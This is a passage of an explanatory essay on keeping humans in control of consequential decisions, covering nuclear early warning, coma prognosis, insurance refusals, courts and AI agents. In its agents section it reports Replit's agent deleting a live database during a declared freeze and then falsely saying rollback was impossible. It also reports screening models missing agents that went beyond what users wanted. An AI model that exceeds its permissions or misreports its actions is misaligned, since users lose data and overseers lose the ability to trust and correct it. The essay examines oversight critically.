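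If the Soviet Union had replaced Petrov with software, people would still have made the launch decision, but with a confirmed attack on the screen and a few minutes left to decide.

Most commitments since then concern the launch itself.

| Commitment | Form | What people must do | Does it cover early warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear policy, 2022 | Government policy | Stay in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Yes, through the word "informing" |
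| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Leaders' statement | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | Statement of policy in a statute | Take positive action to carry out the president's decision | Only in part, by protecting nuclear safeguards in general |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | Unfinished bill | Make any decision to launch or detonate | No |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | An American official's spoken account | Be "involved" in major military actions | No |

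The 2022 American policy is the most useful of these for Petrov's problem, because it covers the information the president receives as well as the launch. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. But governments can change a policy without a vote. A person "in the loop" may also still have nothing to check a warning against.

The Senate committee's draft would bar the military from using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association points out that the draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2 June proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president might therefore have to choose between attack plans that software had drawn up, each with an estimate of deaths that nobody had time to check.

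The UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution in 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. The states that own most of the world's nuclear weapons seem more willing to promise human control to each other, or on their own, than to let other countries set the terms.

The latest promise is also the vaguest. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and on 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC what they had agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the agreement from that interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being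 involved.

The first version would cover a drone attacking a single lorry, while the other two might not, since nobody has defined "major". None of them requires a person to decide, because an officer who starts an operation in the morning and leaves software to run it is "involved". Bessent also didn't single out nuclear weapons, although a nuclear launch is plainly a major military action.

Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader but doesn't specifically mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Unlike the 2024 statement, the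 new understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but it gives outsiders much less to hold either government to. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the agreement in writing.

### Why a human at the launch decision isn't enough

This leaves open how militaries may use AI to detect an attack. Real attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. If a system never missed an attack but gave a false alarm once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Even if engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, or about one every 2,700 years, an alarm would still be as likely to be false as real.

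The better system would be much harder to doubt. Nobody alive would have seen it fail, and an officer who hesitated would have no example like Petrov's to point to. Automation bias develops from this kind of record. The president would have the authority to refuse but would probably feel unable to use it.

AI could also remove the checks that allow officers to doubt a warning. Warning centres traditionally look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as satellites that detect heat and radars that detect objects in flight, because the two are unlikely to produce the same error. If a program merges their data into a single assessment, a fault in the program can affect both, and the officer can no longer see when the radar has detected nothing.

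There are still good reasons to use AI in early warning. Software that recognises sunlight on clouds might have stopped the 1983 alarm before it reached Petrov, and faster analysis could give a president eight minutes to decide instead of five. A complete ban would give up those benefits and leave in place older systems with a record of false alarms.

One compromise would be to use AI to identify possible false alarms but not to confirm attacks. The software could flag to the officers that a signal looks like a reflection, but only people checking separate sensors could declare an attack real. An enemy might try to fool the software into dismissing a real attack, which would be disastrous for a country that had to launch immediately but less so for one with submarines at sea. The rule would also need to keep somebody in Petrov's position, with the raw data from each sensor and no punishment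 for erring on the side of caution.

Even that would address only one way a launch could come about. The report about the Chinese ship had nothing to do with missile warning. If the boarding had gone ahead and led to shooting, Trump and Xi could have faced a nuclear crisis over a cargo that didn't exist, even with every sensor working properly and people making every decision.

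## Medical treatment, insurance and the courts

Requiring a person to decide should be much easier in hospitals and courts than in war, because there is more time. A president who hears of a missile launch has minutes to think. An intensive care doctor considering whether to switch off a ventilator usually has days, and can examine the patient again or ask a colleague. A judge may have months. But a doctor who gives up on a patient too early may never find out, whereas everyone would know about a mistaken nuclear launch within the hour.

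### Triage, livers and unspoken wishes

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Software can suggest a category from a patient's pulse, temperature and a few typed sentences. A wrong category is often reversible, but only if a nurse checks the waiting room again and moves the patient up. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes an Illinois nursing bill that would bar AI from performing tasks including triage, admission, discharge and transfer decisions.

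Organ allocation is already partly automatic. Since 2002 the United States has ranked adults waiting for a liver mainly by a formula that uses blood tests to estimate their risk of dying within three months. Before that, a patient's place depended more on waiting time and on doctors' impressions of the symptoms. No person chooses between the patients, though a surgeon can still decline an organ on a patient's behalf.

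This is advance determination, and it seems right here, since leniency towards one patient would deprive another of the liver. People still influence the process, though. In 2012 it emerged that doctors at several German hospitals had falsified test results to move their own patients up the list. The people who design the formulas also make value judgements. Critics of Britain's formula, which dates from 2018, object that it counts only the next five years of survival, so a 25-year-old gets no credit for the decades after that.

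Some proposed software would predict what an unconscious patient would want. If the patient left no instructions, doctors normally ask the family, who are often wrong. A 2006 review of studies by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that the relatives likely to decide for a patient correctly predicted the patient's answers to hypothetical questions about 68% of the time. Ethicists have since proposed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical model based on surveys of similar people. A later version would be a language model trained on the patient's own messages and writings.

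Such a predictor might well beat 68%. But it would be predicting answers to a questionnaire, and people sometimes change their minds once they are ill. Nobody can check the prediction against the patient's real choice, because the patient never gets to make it. The prediction would probably be most useful as one more piece of evidence for the family, preferably shown to them after they have said what they think, so that it doesn't influence their initial view.

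### Mistakes that hide themselves

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old who is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage. The doctors expect that he will never regain consciousness, or will do so only with a very poor quality of life. After talking to his family, they withdraw life support and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake, because his death appears to confirm the prognosis.

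Suppose a model forecasts that 100 coma patients will never recover, and that 10 of them would in fact recover with more treatment.

| | Doctors continue treatment for all 100 | Doctors withdraw it from all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 10 | 0 |
| Patients who don't | 90 | 100 |
| Forecasts that look correct | 90% | 100% |

Withdrawing treatment from the 100 patients makes the model's predictions look perfect, because none of the patients recover. The predictions would look just as accurate if the patients had been chosen at random. If engineers then retrain the model on the hospital's records, the ten patients who could have recovered with treatment will be added to the examples of patients who could not recover, and the next version will predict lower chances of recovery for similar patients.

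A prediction can also fulfil itself without anyone switching off a machine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a hypothetical cancer treatment with severe side effects. The treatment helps only patients with fast-growing tumours, who also have the worst prognosis. Doctors who want to spare patients pointless suffering use an accurate survival model and stop treating those with the poorest forecasts. They end up withholding the treatment from the patients it would help and giving it to those it won't, yet the model still separates good prognoses from bad ones as well as it did before.

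How often this happens with real patients is hard to measure, because no one can know whether a patient who died would have recovered with more treatment. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients at a Pittsburgh centre who had died after cardiac arrest. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because the neurological outlook seemed poor, and the rest died of organ failure or another arrest. Small groups of experts estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 64% of cases, which is the figure people tend to quote. All the experts on a case put it at 1% or more in only 16% of cases, and at 10% or more in just 18 cases.

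These are opinions about what would have happened, from people who knew the patient had died. The timing is stronger evidence. Half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons came within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

Studies of patients whose treatment continued are more informative. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors didn't withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, a third of them were alive with at most moderate disability. Among the patients who later did well, 5 of the 29 tested in the first week lacked normal eye reflexes, a standard sign of a hopeless case, but only 1 of 33 lacked them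 on the last test within two weeks. No patient with two or more bad signs in that period did well.

That supports waiting and combining tests, but with at most 33 good recoveries to test against, the true rate of false alarms from two bad signs could still be as high as about 9%. Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew treatment early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, so most of them probably wouldn't have recovered. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reported no unexpected late recovery among patients at another hospital who stayed on life support despite poor findings.

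Prognosis after cardiac arrest seems fairly reliable when doctors make it carefully, and the bigger danger is that they won't. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that in one group of patients, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of those whose outlook was still uncertain.

All of these studies concern doctors' own forecasts, with little or no AI involved. Having a doctor review the model's forecast therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the doctor learned from the same kind of record. Information that earlier decisions haven't shaped does help. A clinical trial described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* generally delays the forecast for 72 hours and assigns it to an outside doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about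 life support. Proving a model right takes far more, because to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its forecasts of no recovery are wrong, hospitals would have to keep treating about 300 patients with such forecasts and see none recover. Few families would agree to months of intensive care for that purpose.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health recommends that humans remain in full control of medical decisions. It suggests that AI offer ranked options instead of a single answer, that clinicians be able to override it, and that machine autonomy be "intrinsically reversible". Here "reversible" applies to the delegation of authority. A hospital can withdraw the authority it gave a program, but that doesn't undo a death that has already resulted. The guidance also calls for developers and users to keep assessing AI in actual use. This is good advice for most tools,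 but an ordinary assessment would give the model in the table a perfect score.

### Who may refuse to pay

An insurer can decide whether a patient gets an operation. Under prior authorization, the patient's doctor has to ask the insurer for approval before treating, and the insurer judges whether the treatment is medically necessary.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), AI and other software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. Whoever refuses care must give the treating doctor their name and direct telephone number. Ordinary health plan staff can approve care without a licensed professional.

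The list of things to consider is better than just requiring "meaningful" review, and the phone number makes it harder to use the software to avoid responsibility. But neither the law nor the California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), sets a minimum time for each case. The guidance mostly restates the prohibitions and explains the rules against discrimination.

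Other states have followed. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) counts four that passed laws in 2025, and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists another seven for 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. The American Medical Association notes that Texas forbids an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", while Nebraska only says that AI can't be the sole basis for one, so a Nebraska reviewer who glances at the file and agrees with the software may have supplied a second basis. Utah will require reviewers to use independent medical judgement from January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Washington makes insurers report what share of their refusals AI aided, which could help show where to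 investigate.

These laws leave out many workers. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), most American workers with insurance through their jobs are in plans that their employers fund themselves, and federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. The Trump administration also wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws.

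Families suing UnitedHealth since 2023 allege that it used a program called nH Predict to cut off nursing care for elderly patients, and that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. The company denies that the program makes coverage decisions. KFF reported in May 2026 that such suits were still pending.

Even if the 90% figure is right, it isn't the program's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Patients appealed only 1% of the 73 million claims refused in the insurance marketplaces in 2023, according to a KFF count reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*. A wrong refusal is therefore hard to detect, much like a wrong prognosis. The insurer records a refusal that nobody contested, and a program trained on those records will treat it as correct.

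Requiring a licensed reviewer to sign each refusal does not guarantee that the reviewer considers the case, either. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine tests.

### Medicare's trial

In January 2026 the US government began a six-state trial of prior authorization in traditional Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The trial, called WISeR, covers 13 services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies use AI to help review the requests. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every refusal, and that the companies receive a share of the money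 Medicare saves. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

A company with poor quality scores loses only 5% to 10% of its payment, according to contract records that EFF, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. Because few people appeal, that penalty may not deter much. A reviewer who overrules the software to approve a treatment also costs their employer money.

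The early months went badly. Hanson describes a government letter to the New Jersey contractor about 459 cases still awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days instead of the promised three. EFF found that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them refused more than it approved. In KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), an Oklahoma radiologist recalls documenting four times that a patient had no numbness, then receiving a refusal that cited numbness. Doctors suspect that AI garbled the files. The head of Oklahoma's contractor said he hadn't heard of any such errors, and the contractors say that humans make the final decisions. A clinician who had read the radiologist's file with any care would have caught the mistake, although a tired clinician can misread a file too.

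There is some evidence that human review made a difference. EFF's complaint, as Healthcare Dive reports, cites a Washington Post article on requests in Texas, where reviewers at first approved 62% and the figure rose to 84% after a human looked at them. On those numbers, people reversed 58% of the initial refusals. They did much more than confirm earlier decisions, but the first stage was turning away many patients who qualified.

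The first independent results came out in the autumn. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that over six months, patients in the six states received 15% fewer of the back injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Use of untargeted services didn't change significantly. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that the data include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients could be larger.

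Nobody knows yet whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, as the lead researcher, Hannah Neprash, said. Both the trial's supporters and its critics would have predicted these figures. To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients who went without care and see how many ended up in more pain or in hospital. Congress may act before then, since the law that funds the government runs out on 11 December and some members want the next funding law to end the trial.

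### Why the laws guard refusals

The state laws and the Medicare trial all give software more freedom to approve requests than to refuse them. Insurers already work roughly this way. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* cites a survey in which about three in four health plans used AI to approve requests, while only 8% to 12% used it to support refusals.

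One reason is that an approval leaves an earlier human decision in place, since the patient's own doctor has examined the patient and asked for the treatment. A denial by software overrules that doctor, often without any information the doctor lacked.

The two mistakes also do different kinds of harm. An insurer that wrongly approves a scan loses the price of the scan, while a patient who wrongly goes without one may lose months in which a tumour was still operable. The insurer has a financial reason to look for wrongful approvals, but nobody there loses anything when a patient doesn't contest a wrongful refusal. A human reviewer is therefore most useful for checking refusals that nobody else would check.

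Approvals can also cause harm. Back surgery can cripple someone who never needed it, and officials defend the Medicare trial partly as protection against unnecessary procedures. UNESCO's rule would cover an irreversible operation whether the insurer approved or denied it. The laws seem to rely on the surgeon and the patient to decide whether to operate, which is reasonable unless the surgeon is committing fraud. For the few services where that is a serious worry, a human check on approvals might be worth the delay.

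The bigger gap in a law about refusals is care that nobody requests. A doctor who expects a long fight with the insurer may suggest painkillers instead of an injection. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer interviewed by KFF Health News, skipped an extra appointment that his clinic wanted, which would have meant a five-hour round trip. The law wouldn't protect him, because no software refused him anything. Some of the 15% drop may come from cases like these.

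### Judges

Legislators have reserved decisions to judges much as they have to doctors. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 does both. It allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis and treatment but leaves the decision to the medical professional, and it gives patients a right to know when doctors use AI. It also reserves to judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings.

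Italy's rule is stricter than a requirement that a judge sign the judgement, because it also covers the weighing of evidence. If software has decided which witness is credible, there may be little left for the judge to decide. An Italian judge who let a program weigh the testimony would break the law even if they made the final ruling entirely themselves.

China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in an opinion of December 2022. Under the opinion, AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only as a reference, remain responsible for their rulings, and may stop using AI at any time. But the opinion also encourages software that warns when a ruling departs from those in similar cases. Such warnings could expose bribery or carelessness. They could also leave judges less free to reject the AI's output, if they worry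 that disagreeing with it will attract attention.

According to recital 61 of the EU's AI Act, AI can support judges, but final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law and helps courts interpret it, but it creates no duty by itself. The Act's binding provisions classify software that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, which means it is allowed under conditions. American rules on this are less extensive. A 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making important criminal justice decisions without human involvement, and Khan counts it among the most minimal versions of the idea.

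### "Death is different"

American courts set a stricter rule for death sentences long before anyone proposed to automate them. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down existing death penalty laws, largely because juries were imposing death erratically. North Carolina responded by making death sentences automatic for first-degree murder. The Court struck that law down too, by five votes to four, in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). Justice Potter Stewart's lead opinion reasoned that a death sentence requires greater reliability than any prison sentence because death is final. Before a state can impose it, someone has to consider the character of the offender and the circumstances of the crime.

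North Carolina's statute worked like a very short program, imposing a death sentence whenever the jury convicted. Elected legislators had debated the rule and written it in advance, which gave it more democratic legitimacy than a hospital board's standing order for a painkiller pump, but the Court still rejected it. Stewart objected that it treated people as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". A defibrillator's settings treat patients in much the same way, but they deliver a shock that the patient wants.

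The doctrine requires individual consideration, which only people could give in 1976, but it doesn't quite require that a human decide. Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio*, the Court held that the sentencer must be free to weigh almost anything the defendant offers in mitigation. A fixed formula can't do that, because nobody can list every relevant fact about a life beforehand. But a modern language model could read the whole file and respond to all of it. Insisting on a human decision therefore takes a further argument, such as the argument about dignity or the argument that only officials the public can remove should hold this power.

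The requirement of individual consideration is also narrow. In 1991 the Court declined to extend it to mandatory sentences of life without parole for adults, although nobody can give back years spent in prison either. American constitutional law is thus much closer to UNESCO's clause on life and death than to its clause on irreversible decisions.

### If the humans disagree with each other

All these rules protect the judgement of doctors and judges, which can depend heavily on who is on duty. In 48% of the cases in Elmer and colleagues' study, the experts disagreed over whether the patient had even a 1% chance, and experts from the hospital that had treated the patients were more pessimistic than outsiders. Judges can vary even more. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge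 and an 88% chance before another in the same building. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a study in which Georgia defendants who had killed white victims had 4.3 times the odds of a death sentence, after adjustment for other factors, but it upheld McCleskey's death sentence.

Software could do better on some of these decisions. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could help New York judges jail up to 42% fewer defendants before trial without increasing misconduct, mainly missed court dates, among those released. The fact that humans ran the Miami asylum lottery does not justify it.

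But consistent decisions can still be inaccurate. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had often received less care for the same illness, so the algorithms consistently underestimated their needs.

Disagreement between people can also help researchers find mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues faced a version of Hans's problem, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They got round it partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who handled similar cases. The lenient judges had released the sort of people whom the strict ones jailed, so there was a record of how those people behaved. Similarly, researchers can study coma patients because some hospitals keep treating people whom others would give up on. If one program made all these decisions in the same way, researchers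 would lose this comparison, and the program's mistakes would be much harder to find.

That is a reason to vary practice deliberately rather than accept whatever variation already exists. Hospitals could compare longer and shorter waits before withdrawing treatment, with the family's consent. Courts could use software to look for inconsistency without letting it pass sentence. Since the 1970s, Georgia law has required the state's supreme court to compare each death sentence with those in similar cases. A program could do that more thoroughly and flag any sentence that juries seldom impose for a comparable crime. As with the insurance laws, it should work in only one direction, so that judges could use the result to overturn a death sentence but never to impose one.

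## Irreversible actions by AI agents and permanent transfers of authority

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money. It can take hundreds of actions in a morning, and a person who had to approve every one might as well do the work alone. Very few of these actions matter much, so the practical problem is to identify the irreversible ones before the agent takes them.

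### Cleaning up a customer database

Under most confirmation rules, the developer or the agent classifies each action by whether anyone could undo it. The agent carries out reversible actions and asks a person before taking the others. The developer also adds backups and delays to make more actions reversible, so the agent needs to ask less often.

Suppose a small company tells an agent to clean up a database of 50,000 customers.

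| Step | Can anyone undo it? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the database, and test that the copy can be restored | Yes | Goes ahead |
| Put 9,000 phone numbers into one format | Yes, from the copy | Goes ahead and logs each change |
| Merge 1,200 pairs of duplicate records | Yes, but it gets harder once staff edit the merged records | Merges the obvious pairs and asks about 60 doubtful ones |
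| Remove 3,100 customers who have bought nothing for six years | Not once the records and their backups are gone | Hides the records for 30 days, then asks before erasing them |
| Email everyone to check their address | No | Asks, showing the text and the number of recipients |

Hiding the records first gives the sales staff a month to notice that somebody is missing. Holding the emails in an outbox for an hour would also help, but for much less time. The database copy becomes less useful every day, because restoring it would also erase whatever staff had entered since the copy was made. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with text files.

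The wording of the request also affects how well a manager can check it. "Run this command?" gives the manager nothing to check. If the request is "Erase 3,100 customers, of whom 41 have unpaid invoices?", the manager can open those 41 records before deciding, and has one question to answer instead of 3,100.

The weak point is the classification, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may misclassify its actions for the same reason. If it mistakes the live database for a test copy, it will treat erasing it as harmless and won't ask for approval.

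### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds apps from requests in plain English. About nine days in, the agent deleted the live database of the app he was building, although he had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrote that the deletion was a catastrophic error and that a rollback wouldn't work, but when Lemkin tried one, it worked.

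The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That separation would have limited the same mistake to test data. He said Replit would also make backups easier to restore and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

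A confirmation box might have helped less. People use a service like Replit partly to avoid writing code, so a line of database code gives them little to judge by. The agent also wrongly said that the deletion could not be reversed. If Lemkin had believed it, the records would have been lost even though a rollback was available.

### What the written rules ask for

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. Conventus Law lists it among the country's non-binding guidance, so it is soft law, like UNESCO's Recommendation.

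The current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator. It makes reversibility one of the factors in judging an agent's risk, along with how much the agent can do and how freely it decides. Companies should set checkpoints that need human approval, "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions". The framework describes four levels of human involvement, which would work out like this for the customer database:

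- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person approves every action, including the phone numbers.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent asks at significant steps, such as before writing to the database, and the person can take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent asks only at critical steps or failures, such as before deleting the database.
- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent never asks, though someone may audit its work later.

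The last level breaks UNESCO's rule whenever the agent does something irreversible. The level before it can also break the rule. IMDA gives payments above a set amount as an example of what needs approval at that level, so a payment just below the limit would go through without approval, even if the company could never get the money back.

IMDA concedes that watching every agent continuously is impractical at scale. After feedback from more than 60 companies, it added advice to monitor how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. It is useful to log response times as well as refusals. Someone who takes one second to approve deleting the records of 3,100 customers can't have opened any of the 41 files, although a ten-minute response doesn't prove that the person reviewed them.

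Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on the same day in January. The document explains how Claude should behave and why, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to the constitution, stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to ask without halting the work, or make its choices clear and reversible. But Claude should take special care before potentially destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Economists make the same argument about option value, though here it applies to a single command.

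A 2025 edition of the Model Spec, the equivalent document from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, asked models to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, keep side effects small and take care with steps that are hard to reverse. The revision of 29 October 2026 reorganised the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want, but says models should use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. The company in the example never mentioned unpaid invoices, but a model faithful to the company's intent would not take "clean up" to mean writing off the debts.

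The two companies are trying to train a model to check with a person at the right moment, including in situations nobody anticipated. Singapore's framework is addressed to organisations that deploy the model, which can withhold permissions so that the model can't take some actions without a person. Replit's case shows why relying on the model's judgement isn't enough. Permissions alone aren't enough either, because whoever sets them can't foresee every harmful use of an action the agent needs for its work.

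### How often agents act and how often people look

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, examined nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on Claude. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and about 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude classified the actions from what it could see of each one, so the 0.8% is an estimate. It also doesn't measure severity, since an email and a wire transfer count equally.

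If the figure is about right, asking a person before every irreversible action looks feasible, since an agent that takes 1,000 actions would have to ask only eight times. But it is difficult to identify those eight actions. Suppose the software correctly flags seven of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 992. The person then gets about 57 requests, of which 50 are needless, and soon learns that the answer is nearly always yes.

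In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, or from being in the loop to being on the loop. That is a sensible way to supervise programming, where most mistakes can be fixed, but stepping in after an agent has sent an email is too late.

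Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. A perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were fine, so the figure alone doesn't establish rubber-stamping, though people often cite such figures as evidence of it. To find out how many people approve without looking, a company would have to plant some bad requests, or at least publish response times.

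Suppose an agent is about to take 20 harmful actions in a day, and the company can choose how many of the riskiest-looking actions need approval. The more approvals it requires, the less attention each request gets, so counting requests understates the downside of asking more often.

| Requests a day | Harmful actions among them | Share of those that the person catches | Harmful actions stopped |
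|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 80% | About 5 |
| 50 | 14 | 60% | About 8 |
| 400 | 20 | 10% | 2 |

If the company asked staff to review 400 requests a day, it could truthfully tell an auditor that a person had approved every harmful action taken, but it would stop fewer harmful actions than if it asked them to review ten. The best number depends on how fast their attention falls as requests increase, which a company can learn only by measuring its own staff.

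Reducing the need for permission requests is better than looking for the ideal number of them. Anthropic found that sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed-off part of the computer, cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. In 2026 it added a mode in which another model screens actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, the screening wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. That may well be better than a tired person would do. But for irreversible actions, it means that software determines whether a human is asked to decide, which UNESCO's rule doesn't allow for.

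### The dispute of November 2026

Every confirmation rule depends on a person who still has the power to refuse. People could give up that power by granting AI systems authority over society that they couldn't take back. This would be the largest irreversible decision of all, and both its supporters and its opponents call it "handover".

By the autumn of 2026, some people in the industry thought humans would probably hand over authority to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this view the "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson, in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026), reports that Ball thought people shared the view because the outcome seemed inevitable, not because they liked it. Ball "despise[d]" the consensus. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were not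 necessarily OpenAI's.

The argument reached a wider public on 25 November, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). The article cited unnamed sources who said it was "a common view inside Anthropic" that people should give up some of their decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans). Some employees reportedly believed that people would, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

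Mills also reviewed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei told the New York Times that in cases critical to life and safety, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

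Rival executives had already spoken out against a handover to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

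Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. But his view was "mixed" on letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He accepted that companies might have to limit how independently AI builds the next AI systems, and slow some uses to give workers time to adapt.

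Anthropic's CEO then accused his competitors of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei has a point about the products, since all these companies sell agents that do more and more work without asking. It is less clear whether his denial settles the matter. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from his writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He calls the Axios framing uncharitable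 because everyone who uses a coding agent has already given an AI some decision-making power.

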